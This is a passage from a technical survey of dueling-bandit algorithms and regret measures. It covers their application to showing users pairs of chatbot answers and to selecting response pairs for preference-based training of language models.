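*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) replaces most of this optimism with random draws. Its algorithm, D-TS, keeps a probability distribution for each win rate, based on the duels so far. To choose the first arm, D-TS uses RUCB's upper estimates to exclude arms that are unlikely to be the winner. It then draws a value for every win rate from its distribution and picks the remaining arm that beats the most others in those draws. To choose the second arm, it makes fresh draws for each arm's chance of beating the first arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. The first arm's own value is fixed at one half, so D-TS chooses it for both positions if every other draw is lower. Arms that almost certainly beat the first arm are not eligible to be the second, since another duel would add little information.

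D-TS starts its self-duels earlier than RUCB. At round 100 in the table above, B has won 22 of its 55 duels with A, and the chance that a fresh draw puts B above one half is about 7%. For C it is below 1%. So if D-TS has chosen A first, it shows A twice about 92% of the time, while RUCB would always choose B as the second arm. By round 300, B's chance has fallen to about 0.2%.

D-TS may duel a losing arm against itself and learn nothing. If it chooses B first at round 100, a self-duel requires a fresh draw that puts A below one half against B, which again has a probability of about 7%. Each duel between A and B makes a self-duel less likely, and Wu and Liu prove that the expected number of such wasted rounds stays bounded as T grows. Drawing twice is essential because if D-TS reused the draws that made B look best, A would always appear to lose to B, and the mistake would be much harder to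 escape.

Excluding unlikely winners matters when the best arm wins narrowly. Wu and Liu give an example where the winner beats every other arm with probability 0.501, while arm 2 loses to it but beats all the rest with certainty. A count of victories would favour arm 2 for a long time. The exclusion step removes arm 2 once its win rate against the winner is clearly below one half.

When there is a Condorcet winner and some conditions on ties hold, D-TS has a regret bound of order K log T + K² log log T. Wu and Liu score each arm by the share of other arms it beats and average the scores of the two arms in the pair. In the three-arm matrix, A scores 1 and B scores one half, so the pair (A,B) has a regret of 0.25 even though B's gap is only 0.10.

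### What changes between average and strong regret

Average and strong regret grow at the same rate, but strong regret approaches twice the average regret over a long run, because a good algorithm eventually includes the winner in almost all its tests. If the RUCB run above also included 35 early duels between B and C, its average regret after a million rounds would be about 64 and its strong regret about 125. Its weak regret would be 3.5, all from those early duels.

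A factor of two can also come from the details of an algorithm. Du and colleagues improved a method in which each arm has its own learner to choose its opponents. They passed each duel's result to both arms' learners instead of just one, which nearly halved the constant in front of log T.

The choice between average and strong regret affects which duels are best only when the winner isn't a rival's strongest opponent. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.60 and D with probability 0.75, while B beats D with probability 0.78. Using the Kullback-Leibler formula from the earlier lower bound, ruling out D in a million-round run takes roughly this many duels:

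| Opponent for D | Duels | Average regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 106 | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| B | 83 | 14.5 | 20.8 |

Under strong regret, each duel adds 0.25 to the regret with either opponent because D is the worse arm in both pairs, so the learner should use B and finish sooner. Under average regret, the learner should use A because its quality makes up for the extra duels. This conflict doesn't arise in a Bradley-Terry model, where the winner is always the strongest opponent.

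Strong regret also makes trying an arm that may be very bad less attractive. Suppose the learner is showing B against itself when a new arm X becomes available. X has a 5% chance of being better than B by 0.1, and otherwise it is worse by 0.4. About 20 duels are enough to tell which. If X is bad, those duels add 4 to average regret and 8 to strong regret. If X is good, switching to it reduces regret by 0.1 in every later round under both measures, because the learner will be showing an arm against itself either way. Ignoring testing errors, the trial is worthwhile under average regret if at least 760 rounds remain, and under strong regret if at least 1,520 remain.

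Most published guarantees are for average regret. Strong regret is at most twice average regret, so the bound of 1,400 for Versatile-DB in the five-arm example becomes 2,800 for strong regret. Lower bounds on average regret also hold for strong regret, because strong regret is never less than average regret.

Converting a bound on average regret to binary strong regret, the measure in the WS-S bound, takes a larger factor, which depends on the winner's smallest gap m. A round that isn't a self-duel of the winner adds 1 to binary strong regret but may add as little as m/2 to average regret, so the average-regret bound must be multiplied by 2/m. With m = 0.2, the 1,400 for Versatile-DB becomes 14,000.

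## Choosing two responses to show a user

A chatbot that shows two answers and asks the user to pick one is running a duel, but the arms change with every question. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, give the example of a student who wants a proof when asking about a definition and numbered steps when asking about a computation. Suppose a tutor can answer in three styles, with these utilities for that student:

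| Question | Proof | Numbered steps | Short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Computation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the learner always shows the proof in both places, its weak, average and strong regret are all zero on the definition and 0.7 on the computation. If it shows the proof next to the numbered steps, its weak regret is zero on both questions, because one of the two is always the best answer. Its average regret is 0.2 on the definition and 0.35 on the computation, and its strong regret is twice that. Showing both answers therefore keeps weak regret at zero even if the learner can't tell the two kinds of question apart. To keep average or strong regret low, it has to know which answer suits which question.

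### Regret when the prompt changes

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, here the user's prompt, before each duel and chooses two of the responses available for that prompt. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) uses the same utility formulas as for fixed arms, but measures the shortfall from the best response to the current prompt. The weak regret of showing responses i and j in round t is u_t(best(t)) − max{u_t(i), u_t(j)}, where u_t(i) is the utility of response i in that round and best(t) is the response with the highest utility. Average regret replaces the maximum with the mean of the two utilities.

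Few prompts repeat exactly, so the learner has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Most papers assume that d known numbers, called features, describe each response to each prompt, and that the response's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights that stay the same in every round. One feature might be the response's length, and another might be 1 if the response gives a proof when the prompt asks for a definition, and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response wins a duel depends only on how its features differ from those of the other response. A duel between two responses that differ only in length therefore gives evidence about the weight on length, which applies to every later prompt.

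### The √T guarantees

Saha and Gopalan (2020) proposed two algorithms for this setting in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Later papers usually cite the algorithms from an article Saha published in 2021. MaxInP keeps the responses that could still be the best, given the duels so far, and shows the two whose comparison is most uncertain. Sta'D goes through several stages of increasing precision in each round. It eliminates responses that are clearly worse than another and shows a pair as soon as it finds one it can't yet compare precisely enough.

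CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, adds random noise to every response's estimated utility, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, then shows the highest-ranked response. For the second response, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first, much as RUCB does. Oh and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, since real preferences may not be linear in the features. Their method, NVLDB, also gives less weight to duels with noisier outcomes.

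The table leaves out constants and factors of log T. K is the number of responses available for each prompt.

| Algorithm | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|
| MaxInP | d√T |
| Sta'D | √(dT log K) |
| CoLSTIM | d√T, or √(dT) if the features vary enough |
| Sup-CoLSTIM, a version that works in stages | √(dT log K) |
| NVLDB | d√(sum of the outcome variances) + √(dT) |

With ten features and 10,000 prompts, d√T is 1,000 and √(dT) is about 316. Saha and Gopalan also proved a lower bound of order √(dT), so Sta'D is close to optimal when K is small.

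The NVLDB bound improves on d√T when most duels are one-sided. A duel that one response wins with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when p is 0.95. But a learner with low average regret mostly shows two responses of nearly equal utility, so most of its duels are close to even. If they all were, the variance term would still be half of d√T. The guarantee also requires a network whose width grows like T⁶. Earlier work needed T¹⁴, but even T⁶ is around 10¹⁸ for a thousand prompts, ignoring constants, so the proof doesn't cover any network someone could build.

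### Whether weak regret has a better rate

All these bounds are for average regret. They also hold for weak regret, which is never larger, but none of the papers proves a better rate for it. Bengs and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. For any algorithm and any long enough run, there is a problem on which the algorithm's weak regret is of order √(dT), or d√T if every feature can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

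This differs from the constant bounds for fixed arms, such as the one Wang and Ding proved for TG-ITE, because of the hard problems used in the proof. Each feature is +1 or −1 and each weight is +1/√T or −1/√T, so in a run of 10,000 rounds the weights are ±0.01. The best response has the right sign on every feature, and each wrong sign lowers a response's value by 0.02. With d = 10 features, if the better response shown in each round has five wrong signs, weak regret is 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over the run, which equals d√T.

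Learning the signs takes too long to prevent this. Two responses that differ in one feature have utilities 0.02 apart, so the better one wins with probability 0.505. By the Hoeffding bound, identifying it with a 5% chance of error takes about 60,000 duels, six times the length of the run. A longer run doesn't help, because the weights in the hard problem shrink as T grows. The constant in the proof is less than one millionth, so the theorem describes how weak regret grows in the worst case but gives little information about its size.

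The √T rate in these hard problems comes from near-ties that get closer as T grows. The changing prompts don't cause it, because the best response is the same in every round. Such near-ties also push weak regret to order √(KT) with fixed arms. The constant bounds are for problems whose gaps stay the same as T grows, and the theorem doesn't rule out a similar bound for prompts. Suppose the best response to every prompt leads by at least Δ. Once the learner has estimated every utility to within Δ/2, its top-ranked response is always the best one, so the learner can use the other place for testing. This might lead to a bound that doesn't grow with T, but none of these papers proves one.

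The fixed-arm algorithms don't carry over, because they keep a record for each arm and the incumbent from one prompt may be a bad answer to the next. Bengs and colleagues showed this in simulations with 50 responses and ten features, redrawing the features at random each round. D-TS, the double Thompson sampling method for fixed arms, did hardly any better at average regret than choosing pairs at random, because a response's number carried no information from one round to the next. CoLSTIM did best, and MaxInP was only slightly better than random, although both ran with simplified settings.

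The smallest gap is also a poor measure of difficulty when prompts change. Among thousands of prompts, some will have two responses that are almost equally good. A bound like K/Δ then becomes enormous, even though picking the worse one for those prompts adds almost no regret.

For ordinary bandits with numerical rewards, *Breaking the √T Barrier* (2022) shows that regret can grow logarithmically if the contexts are random and meet some regularity conditions. A rough calculation, ignoring constants, shows how. After t rounds, the error in the estimated utilities is about 1/√t. The learner picks the wrong response only when the two best are closer than that, which happens on about 1/√t of the prompts, and each mistake lowers the reward by about 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is therefore about 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T rounds.

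Weak regret could be even lower under the same assumptions. If the learner shows its two top-ranked responses, it misses the best one only when three responses are within 1/√t of one another. That happens on about 1/t of the prompts, so the expected loss is about 1/t^1.5, which has a finite sum over t. This argument is heuristic, and it assumes that comparing these pairs gives the learner enough information to keep improving its estimates. But it suggests that the advantage of weak regret may be much larger for random prompts than the worst-case theorem implies.

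### What the user loses by choosing

Weak regret assumes that the user ends up with the better of the two answers. In general, the expected loss is

weak regret + (chance of ending up with the worse answer) × (difference in utility)

The expected loss equals weak regret if the user has no chance of choosing the worse response, average regret if that chance is one half, as when the user picks at random, and strong regret if it is one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance is never above one half, so the expected loss is always between weak and average regret.

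If a user sees two answers with utilities 1 and 0, where 1 is the best available, they pick the better one with probability 0.731. The expected utility of the chosen answer is therefore 0.731, and the loss is 0.269. Weak regret is 0 and average regret is 0.5. The table shows the same calculation for the best answer paired with answers of different quality.

| Shortfall of the other answer | Chance that the user picks it | Expected loss | Average regret | Strong regret |
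|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.269 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.278 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.238 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.033 | 2.5 | 5 |

The expected loss peaks when the other answer is about 1.3 worse than the best, then falls because users rarely pick an answer that is obviously bad. Average and strong regret keep rising as the other answer gets worse. Average regret almost exactly matches the expected loss when the two answers are nearly as good as each other, because the user is about equally likely to pick either. Weak regret is closer to the expected loss when the other answer is much worse.

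The expected loss may be small, but it is above zero for every pair of answers with different utilities. Testing a worse answer next to the best one therefore now adds to the loss, and with fixed arms the total loss again grows like log T. The constant bounds for weak regret describe the user's actual loss only if the user never picks the worse answer.

The numbers also depend on how noisy the user's choices are. The model that Puech and colleagues use multiplies the difference in utility by a parameter β before applying the logistic formula. The table uses β = 1. With β = 4, one of the values in their simulations, the user picks the better of two answers with utilities 1 and 0 about 98% of the time, and the loss falls from 0.269 to 0.018.

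The analysis so far treats noise in users' choices as error. Bengs and colleagues likewise describe it as a noisy perception of the utilities, but the probabilities can also represent users with different tastes. If 27% of users prefer the second answer, they lose nothing by choosing it, and showing both answers serves them better than showing only the more popular one. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't separate mistakes from differences in taste. If users' tastes differ, even weak regret can overstate the loss, because it uses the same best answer for everyone.

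### Reading time and harmful answers

A user who wants an answer also loses the time it takes to read the second one, unlike an annotator who is paid to compare the two. If a poor answer takes half the user's attention, the user gets roughly the average value of the two, which supports using average regret. But reading time usually depends more on an answer's length than on its quality, so an excellent second answer takes about as long to read as a poor one of similar length.

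In that case the loss is better described as weak regret plus a fixed penalty for every round with two different answers. With a penalty of 0.1 and the four arms used earlier (utilities 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.0), showing the best answer with any other gives a loss of 0.1, whether the other has utility 0.9 or 0.0. As under weak regret, there is then no reason to prefer a good challenger to a bad one. As under average regret, the learner still has to stop comparing eventually, because every informative comparison adds at least 0.1 to the loss.

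A harmful second answer is a reason to use strong regret if reading it is enough to do the damage, for example when it is abusive or reveals something the user didn't want to know. If the harm comes only from acting on the answer, the expected loss depends on how often users choose it. Few users will choose advice that is obviously dangerous, so the loss may be small even when the harm would be severe.

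Wrong answers do more harm when users find them more convincing than correct ones. Suppose a correct medical answer has a true utility of 1 and a wrong one has 0, but the wrong one sounds more confident and wins 60% of duels between them. Showing this pair has an expected loss of 0.6, more than its average regret of 0.5. A learner that infers utilities from users' choices would rank the wrong answer first and converge on it, at which point its measured regret would be zero under all three definitions. Changing the type of regret can't correct this, because the error is in the inferred utilities.

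### When the two answers must differ

Asking a user to choose between two identical responses makes little sense, so a system that always shows a pair has to exclude self-duels. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) exclude them by choosing the second response only from those that remain after the first is chosen.

Weak regret can still be zero, since the best answer can appear with any other, but average and strong regret can't. The pair with the lowest average and strong regret is now the best answer with the second-best, so average regret is at least half the gap in utility between them, and strong regret is at least the whole gap. With the four arms above, these minimums are 0.05 and 0.1 per round. Even a learner that knows every utility accumulates 500 in average regret over 10,000 rounds, so total average and strong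 regret grow in proportion to T for any learner. It is therefore more useful to measure excess regret, the amount above this minimum.

To keep average or strong regret low, the learner also has to find the two best answers instead of one. Showing that pair gives more information about which of the two is better, but none about the other answers. With three or more fixed arms, excess regret should therefore still grow like log T, because the learner has to test the other answers and each test adds more regret than the floor. A system could get below the floor by drawing two separate answers from the best persona. These would differ in wording, but the user's choice between them would give no information about which persona is better.

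Average regret has no floor in systems that can show a single answer. Deb and colleagues tested an algorithm that allows self-duels on Wikipedia summaries written by Qwen3.8-27B. The six arms were instructions to write for a five-year-old, a humanities student or an expert, at one of two lengths. Another instance of the model judged the summaries in the role of a humanities student who prefers long ones. The same instruction was therefore best throughout, and average regret levelled off once the algorithm committed to it.

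The test mainly checked whether two runs with the same internal randomness, but different outcomes from the judge, would show the same pairs in every round. The paper's algorithm, RepBTM-SST, did so in 79.5% of cases, against a target of 75%. A version that didn't round its estimates did so in 29%, and Beat-the-Mean, the older method RepBTM-SST builds on, never did. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a preference written into the judge's instructions, but it isn't evidence about which summaries people would prefer.

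### A tutoring study with simulated students

Puech and colleagues studied a case where the floor applies. A tutor has six personas. One gives rigorous proofs, one works through examples, one asks Socratic questions, one explains by intuition and analogy, one writes short cheat-sheets, and one patiently coaches the student through each step. Students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions before leaving. The system starts with no preference data. For every question, it shows answers from two different personas and observes which one the student picks.

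They call their measure "strong regret", but it is the sum of both answers' shortfalls, as in the 2009 paper by Yue and colleagues, or twice average regret. The lowest possible regret in each round is the gap between the best and second-best persona. Random pairs incur more regret than this minimum, and a method's score is the percentage of that excess it removes. Random pairs score 0, and a method would score 100 only if it showed the two best answers to every question. Halving all the regrets to get average regret wouldn't change these percentages.

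The students are simulated. Language models wrote the questions and answers, and the model gpt-6-luna compared the answers while playing a student described in a short profile. It made 16 choices for each pair of answers, covering both orders and both ways of labelling them, because either can affect a model's choice. For each student and question, Puech and colleagues then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results for all 15 pairs of personas. They calculated regret from the resulting utilities, which were not available to the learning methods.

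Their own method, CODuel, describes a student's preferences with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student generally likes each persona, and the seventh measures how closely the student's preferences follow another model's rating of which persona suits the question. After each session, CODuel updates a shared statistical model of how preferences vary among students. It starts from this model with the next student and adjusts its estimates after every choice. CODuel uses the shared model to choose pairs only if it has been predicting earlier students' choices better than learning about each student from scratch.

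They tested the methods on three groups of 350 arrivals, with students and topics that they hadn't used during development. The first group drew on eight new handwritten profiles. The other two had a different student for each arrival, built from combinations of traits such as preferred tone and answer length. Each student in the third group also had two quirks, such as disliking numbered lists.

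| Method | Handwritten profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| RUCB, pooling all students | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| CoLSTIM, learning each student separately | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| COLDB, grouping similar students | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Linear oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

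CODuel removed 44–48% of the excess regret, more than any other learning method tested. The linear oracle uses the same features but knows in advance the settings that work best for each student, so its score is roughly the best a learner of this type could achieve. CODuel's score is 54–57% of the oracle's. The best fixed pair for each student also relies on hindsight, and its high score shows that much of the possible improvement comes from knowing the student's general taste. Adapting to each question adds another 9 to 15 points.

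These percentages leave out the floor, which was 679 to 779 in total, or about 0.08 to 0.09 per question on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the floor included, CODuel's total regret was 34–36% lower than that of random pairs. The floor is also smaller if regret counts only the utility students lose when they pick the worse answer. When the best two answers differ by 0.093, the average gap in the first group, the fitted model implies that a student picks the second-best about 32% of the time. The expected loss is then about 0.03, compared with 0.046 under average regret and 0.093 under the study's own measure.

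Learning from earlier students cut CODuel's excess regret by 23–26% compared with a version that started from scratch with every student, and the advantage was greater for students who arrived later. WS-W needed about 500 duels to find one person's favourite restaurant, so it isn't surprising that 24 choices from one student are too few.

CODuel can explore deliberately by choosing a pair with higher regret now if the user's choice is likely to help later in the session. On the development data, this reduced excess regret by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the two responses always come from different personas, so even the pair that looks best now gives the learner some information.

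The study's main weakness is that the same model simulated both the choices the methods learned from and the utilities Puech and colleagues used to score them. If the model is wrong about what a certain kind of student wants, a method that learns the same mistake scores higher for it. As a check, two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons themselves. The model's choices matched theirs 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, while the two researchers matched each other 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the model follows the student profiles about as well as a person does, but the researchers were also guessing what imaginary students would like, so the check doesn't show how well the model predicts real students' choices.

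They also repeated the evaluation with a second model, Jev, as the judge. CODuel again came first in all three groups, with 20–25% less excess regret than the best competing method. But the two models agreed with each other on 81.4% of the same 204 comparisons, more often than either agreed with the researchers. The models may be more consistent than people, or they may share biases that using a second model can't reveal.

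Puech and colleagues didn't measure whether people were satisfied or learned anything, and they point out that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. A student may prefer the cheat-sheet to the Socratic guide and learn less from it. A method that scored perfectly on their measure would then get better at giving that student the cheat-sheet.

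## Choosing response pairs for training data

Paid annotators lose nothing by comparing two bad responses, so a company that buys comparisons has little reason to care about weak, average or strong regret. It cares how good the model is after training and how many comparisons that took. The relevant loss is the suboptimality of the learned policy. A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and its suboptimality is the best policy's expected utility minus its own. With the four arms used earlier (utilities 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.0), a model that answers with A 70% of the time, B 20% and D 10% has an expected utility of 0.88 and a suboptimality of 0.12, regardless of which pairs the annotators compared.

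This is close to best-arm identification, where every duel counts the same. The learner still has to choose pairs that improve the model, and the pairs that keep regret low often improve it little.

### One rule for users and another for annotators

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two settings. In one, a company runs a chatbot and learns from its users, so every response matters and the loss is average regret. In the other, paid crowdworkers label pairs. The aim is to train the best model with the fewest labels, and low-quality responses are safe to show.

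Their method, SEA, chooses the first response in the same way in both settings. It trains an ensemble of reward models, which predict a response's utility. The models all train on the same comparisons but start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where there is little data. SEA picks one model at random and takes the response that model rates highest.

SEA chooses the second response differently for users and annotators. For users, it draws ensemble members at random until one favours a different response from the first, much as Double Thompson Sampling draws twice. For annotators, it picks the response whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, meaning that the estimate varies most across the ensemble.

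Suppose there are four candidate responses and two ensemble members, which predict these utilities:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| P | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | −3 | 0.3 |
| R | −4 | −8 |

If SEA draws member 1 first, the first response is X. Users would see it with P, member 2's favourite, while annotators would see it with Q. Under the Bradley-Terry model, member 1 gives X a 95% chance of beating Q and member 2 gives it 43%. For X against P, the figures are 62% and 38%. The members' estimates of how bad R is differ even more, but both give X at least a 98% chance of beating it, so an annotator's choice between X and R would hardly help to show which member is right.

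Liu and colleagues compared these two rules with a third, which picks the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain, whether or not either response is good. In the example it would choose Q and R, since the members' estimates of the difference are 1 and 8.3. The task was summarisation, and a separate reward model served as the annotator. During learning, the rule for users gave the best results and the third rule the worst. The rule for annotators produced the best trained model, followed by the third rule and then the rule for users.

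They give two reasons why the rule for users trains the model more slowly. It explores less because it keeps choosing two responses of similarly high quality, and such pairs produce smaller updates. The results are learning curves from a single task with a simulated annotator, so they support the order of the rules better than the size of the differences. The full method was two to five times as sample-efficient as the alternatives, but part of that gain comes from other components, such as extra training on labels from the ensemble itself.

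### A main agent and an enhancer

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) take one response from a main agent, the best policy according to the comparisons so far, and the other from an enhancer, which is there only to make the comparison useful. The theory measures the suboptimality of the main agent alone.

"Best" here includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which discourages the policy from exploiting mistakes in the estimated utilities. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. With this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

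(starting probability) × exp(utility / λ)

If two responses start out equally likely and their utilities differ by 0.2, a λ of 0.1 makes the better one e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other.

Xiong and colleagues describe two kinds of enhancer. If a large and varied set of comparisons already exists, the starting model can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise, the enhancer should be the policy whose difference in utility from the main agent is most uncertain. Its divergence from the main agent, multiplied by λ, may not exceed a measure of that uncertainty. As the uncertainty shrinks, this limit tightens, so the enhancer also approaches the best policy.

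With the second kind of enhancer, the learner doesn't need to start with a good dataset. If d features determine the utilities, about d²/ε² comparisons are enough for at least one of the main agent's policies to come within ε of the best, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the range of utilities. With ten features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 10,000. The learner then uses a validation set to pick the best of the main agent's policies.

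As in weak regret, one of the two responses can be bad without adding to the loss. But weak regret depends on the better response, while this scheme always counts the first one. The table uses the same four arms and ignores the penalty.

| Main agent | Enhancer | Weak regret | Main agent's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 0 | 0 |
| B | D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | A | 0 | 1.0 |

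The main agent's shortfall is never below weak regret and never above strong regret.

The stricter rule makes sense when the goal is a trained model. A learner that always shows A with D has zero weak regret even if it never determines which is better, but a company that must release a single model needs to know which one to choose.

Common ways of choosing the enhancer are much cruder than the theory. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic paired versions of Claude from different stages of training, and that Meta's Llama 2 project also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the main agent and keeps the one that a reward model ranks highest. This limits the divergence from the main agent to at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. If the reward model is reasonably accurate,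 the enhancer's response is usually the better of the two. Weak regret would be calculated from that response, but the main agent's shortfall would stay the same.

### When both responses come from the same policy

A second response can be wasted even if it adds nothing to the loss. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this with two examples, each with three responses. They measure the current policy's suboptimality in each round, including the penalty.

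Both examples concern optimistic learners, which favour utility estimates under which some policy would do very well. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so the learner has to measure how well a policy does relative to a fixed policy, called the calibration policy. The VPO method then draws both responses from the policy that looks best under the optimistic estimates.

In the first example, A has a utility of 1, while B and C have 0. The starting model and VPO's first policy both give each of the three a probability of one third. The calibration policy gives B and C equal probabilities below one quarter, so it shows A more than half the time.

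VPO can get stuck as follows:

1. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, neither response in the first round is A. The outcome then says nothing about A's utility.
2. The learner can therefore give A any utility from 0 to the maximum allowed, r_max. Since the calibration policy mostly shows A, a new policy looks best in comparison if A has utility 0 and B or C has r_max.
3. The next policy gives A a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/λ)), so the next pair almost certainly leaves out A as well, and the same thing happens again.

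Li and Yan prove that if r_max/λ is at least 3, the policy has at least a 4/(9e) chance (about 16%) of staying at least 0.5 below the best policy from the second round until round exp(r_max/λ)/2. This is true however strong the optimism is.

| r_max/λ | Rounds before the guarantee of failure ends |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 10 | about 11,000 |
| 20 | about 240 million |
| 50 | about 2.6 × 10²¹ |

Large ratios are realistic. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 for λ in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. With r_max = 1, those values give ratios of 50 to 100.

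B and C are attractive because it is uncertain how they compare with A, but the duels compare them only with each other. More duels between B and C can't reduce that uncertainty, though a few that included A would show that A is better.

### When the second response comes from a poor reference

One solution is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the duels address the uncertainty directly. Li and Yan say that two other methods, XPO and SELM, can be seen as doing this with the starting model as the calibration policy. Their second example shows how this can fail when the starting model is bad.

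Here A has utility r_max, B has r_max − 2 and C has 0. The starting model gives A and B probability 1/κ each and C the remaining 1 − 2/κ, where κ is at least 4. If λ is at most 1 and κ is at most exp(r_max/λ), then with probability at least 1/64 the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best from the second round until round κ or exp(r_max)/2, whichever comes first.

With r_max = 10, κ = 10,000 and a small λ, the second response is nearly always C. A beats C with probability 99.995%, and B beats C with probability 99.97%. If A and B each duel C 5,000 times, A loses about 0.2 times on average and B about 1.7 times. As long as neither has lost, the optimistic estimate gives both a utility of 10, and the policy shows them equally often. Since B's utility is 2 lower than A's, this policy's expected utility is about 1 below the best, much more than the 0.01 in the theorem.

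The exact failure in the proof has a probability of about 2%. It requires the starting model to show C in all 10,000 rounds (about 14%) and C to lose every time (about 15%). But one or two wins for C would still be weak evidence about whether A or B is better. If A and B met directly, A would win 88% of the time, and by the Hoeffding bound 11 duels would be enough to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error.

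Liu and colleagues tested XPO at three model sizes. It did slightly better than drawing both responses from the current model at the smallest size, but no better at the two larger ones. A problem with exploration could explain this, but so could other parts of the method.

### Pairing successive policies

To fix this, Li and Yan draw one response from the previous policy and the other from the current one. They also replace the fixed calibration policy with the current policy when computing the next policy.

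This solves both examples. In the first, once the current policy mostly shows B and C, a new policy looks best relative to it if A has a high utility, because the current policy rarely shows A. The next policy therefore favours A, and the following duel is likely to compare A with B or C. In the second, both policies soon show C less often, so duels start to compare A with B.

The total suboptimality over T rounds is at most of order

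κ^λ × T^((λ+1)/(λ+2))

with other factors that grow only polynomially in the number of responses and r_max. Here κ describes how far the starting model's probabilities can conflict with human preferences, and the bound leaves out a separate term for the preferences themselves. With λ = 0.02 and κ = 10,000, κ^λ is only about 1.2 and the exponent of T is 0.505, close to a square root. With λ = 1, κ^λ is 10,000 and the exponent is two thirds.

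Earlier regret bounds for the optimistic methods grow like √T but contain a factor that is exponential in r_max/λ. Li and Yan suspect that removing this factor requires a bound that grows faster in T. Their proof covers a fixed set of responses with no prompts, so it doesn't show how well the remedy works for a language model.

### Why a large difference can make a comparison uninformative

The second example fails because an annotator will almost certainly choose a very good response over a very bad one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison that the better response wins with probability p provides p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the difference in utility. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). The table shows how many comparisons it takes to reduce that error to 0.5.

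| True difference in utility | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | about 230 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | about 12,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

The same effect appears in the guarantee of Xiong and colleagues. It includes a factor of 1/γ², omitted above, where γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)) and B limits the size of the feature weights. Here γ is the information from comparing two responses whose utilities differ by B. The factor is about 26 for B = 1 and 22,600 for B = 5, so even a well-chosen enhancer has a much weaker guarantee when utilities can vary widely.

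The table is about measuring how much better one response is than another. Finding out which response is better gets easier as the difference grows, and at a difference of 4 a single comparison is right 98% of the time. A one-sided comparison is therefore uninformative only if the learner already knows which response will win or needs to know how much better it is.

### Wide gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

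*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested rules designed to pick pairs of responses with large differences in quality. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models wrote a response. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the quality varied a great deal. A reward ensemble predicted the quality of each response, and a selection rule picked two. A large Qwen3 model then scored both from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The response with the higher average score became "chosen" and the other "rejected".

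Two of the rules come from research on minimising regret. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) works here like SEA's rule for users. MaxMinLCB first picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival, then picks the rival that seems most likely to beat it.

Two new rules are designed to choose pairs with a wide gap in quality between the responses. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response in one random draw of the utilities with the worst in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response's chance of beating the other is highest under optimistic estimates.

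The researchers also tested random pairs and three other rules. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses, then takes the best and the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes the larger model's response is better.

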